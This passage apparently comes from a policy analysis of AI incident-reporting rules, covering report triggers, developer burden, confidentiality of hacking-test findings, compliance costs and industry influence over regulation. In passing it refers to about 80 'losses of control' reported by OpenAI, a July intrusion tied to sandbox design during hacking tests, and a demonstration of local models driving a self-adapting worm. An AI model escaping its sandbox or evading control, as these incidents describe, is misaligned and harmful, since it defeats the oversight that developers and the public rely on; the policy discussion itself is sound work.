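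California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Federal action looks slower, and in late November Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay until next year, IBTimes UK reported.

### Too many reports, or too few

Wider triggers could give officials too many trivial reports. Models often surprise their developers, and a rule that covered every surprise would be unworkable. Limiting it to surprises that involve dangerous capabilities or broken safety controls would help. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine less urgent events in periodic reports.

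The reporting burden on developers looks manageable. OpenAI described about 80 losses of control to California's Attorney General. If it had spent ten hours on a short notice for each, the total would have been about 800 hours, less than half of one employee's working year. The greater danger for the state is that officials will miss a serious warning among the routine ones.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that rules for frontier developers will miss too much. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a downloaded model may never learn of such an attack. A capability-based definition might cover the model, but it would not give the developer any more information to report. Matias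 and Zhang call for independent incident reporting, which could draw on reports from people other than the developer.

### Sensitive findings

A report on a hacking test may describe a flaw that nobody has patched, and a leak would help attackers. California's plan to give regulators unredacted findings from auditors would increase that danger. Arnold and Llerena reply that laws need clear rules on confidentiality and could let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports. Officials couldn't question the company behind an anonymous report, however.

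Too much secrecy would also keep information from agencies that could use it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing assessments of internal models, because a federal agency may be better able to act on the assessments. They note that the EU AI Act already allows confidential exchanges with other countries under suitable agreements. As a practical compromise, the first notice could describe the type of failure and leave out the exploit, which officials could request through a secure channel.

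### Cost and the influence of large developers

Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, warned that OpenAI's competitors may be less able to afford stronger safeguards. Part of the cost grows with use, so a company that runs fewer models needs less computing power to monitor them, but the engineering work is harder to scale down.

Legislators could require isolation and monitoring from anyone who tests a frontier model's hacking skill, and reserve yearly audits for large developers. This would be more precise than exempting small companies, as SB 53 does from its framework requirement, because a small company can also run a dangerous test.

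Large developers may also welcome rules that burden their rivals. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked California to strengthen it a year later. OpenAI's June plan would override state laws on the same risks, so a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. AI Central argues that the companies whose engineering caused the July intrusion largely wrote the response to it, and that their remedies neglect how sandboxes are designed and how dangerous tests are run. That criticism applies to general duties of care and audits of company procedures, but less to OpenAI's August request, which concerned monitoring and security during such tests.

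Independent experts can also have ties to the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has since joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and neither shows that its advice is wrong. As a safeguard, California's advisers suggest that state officials consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own. The state would then need enough technical staff to recognise a poor audit.
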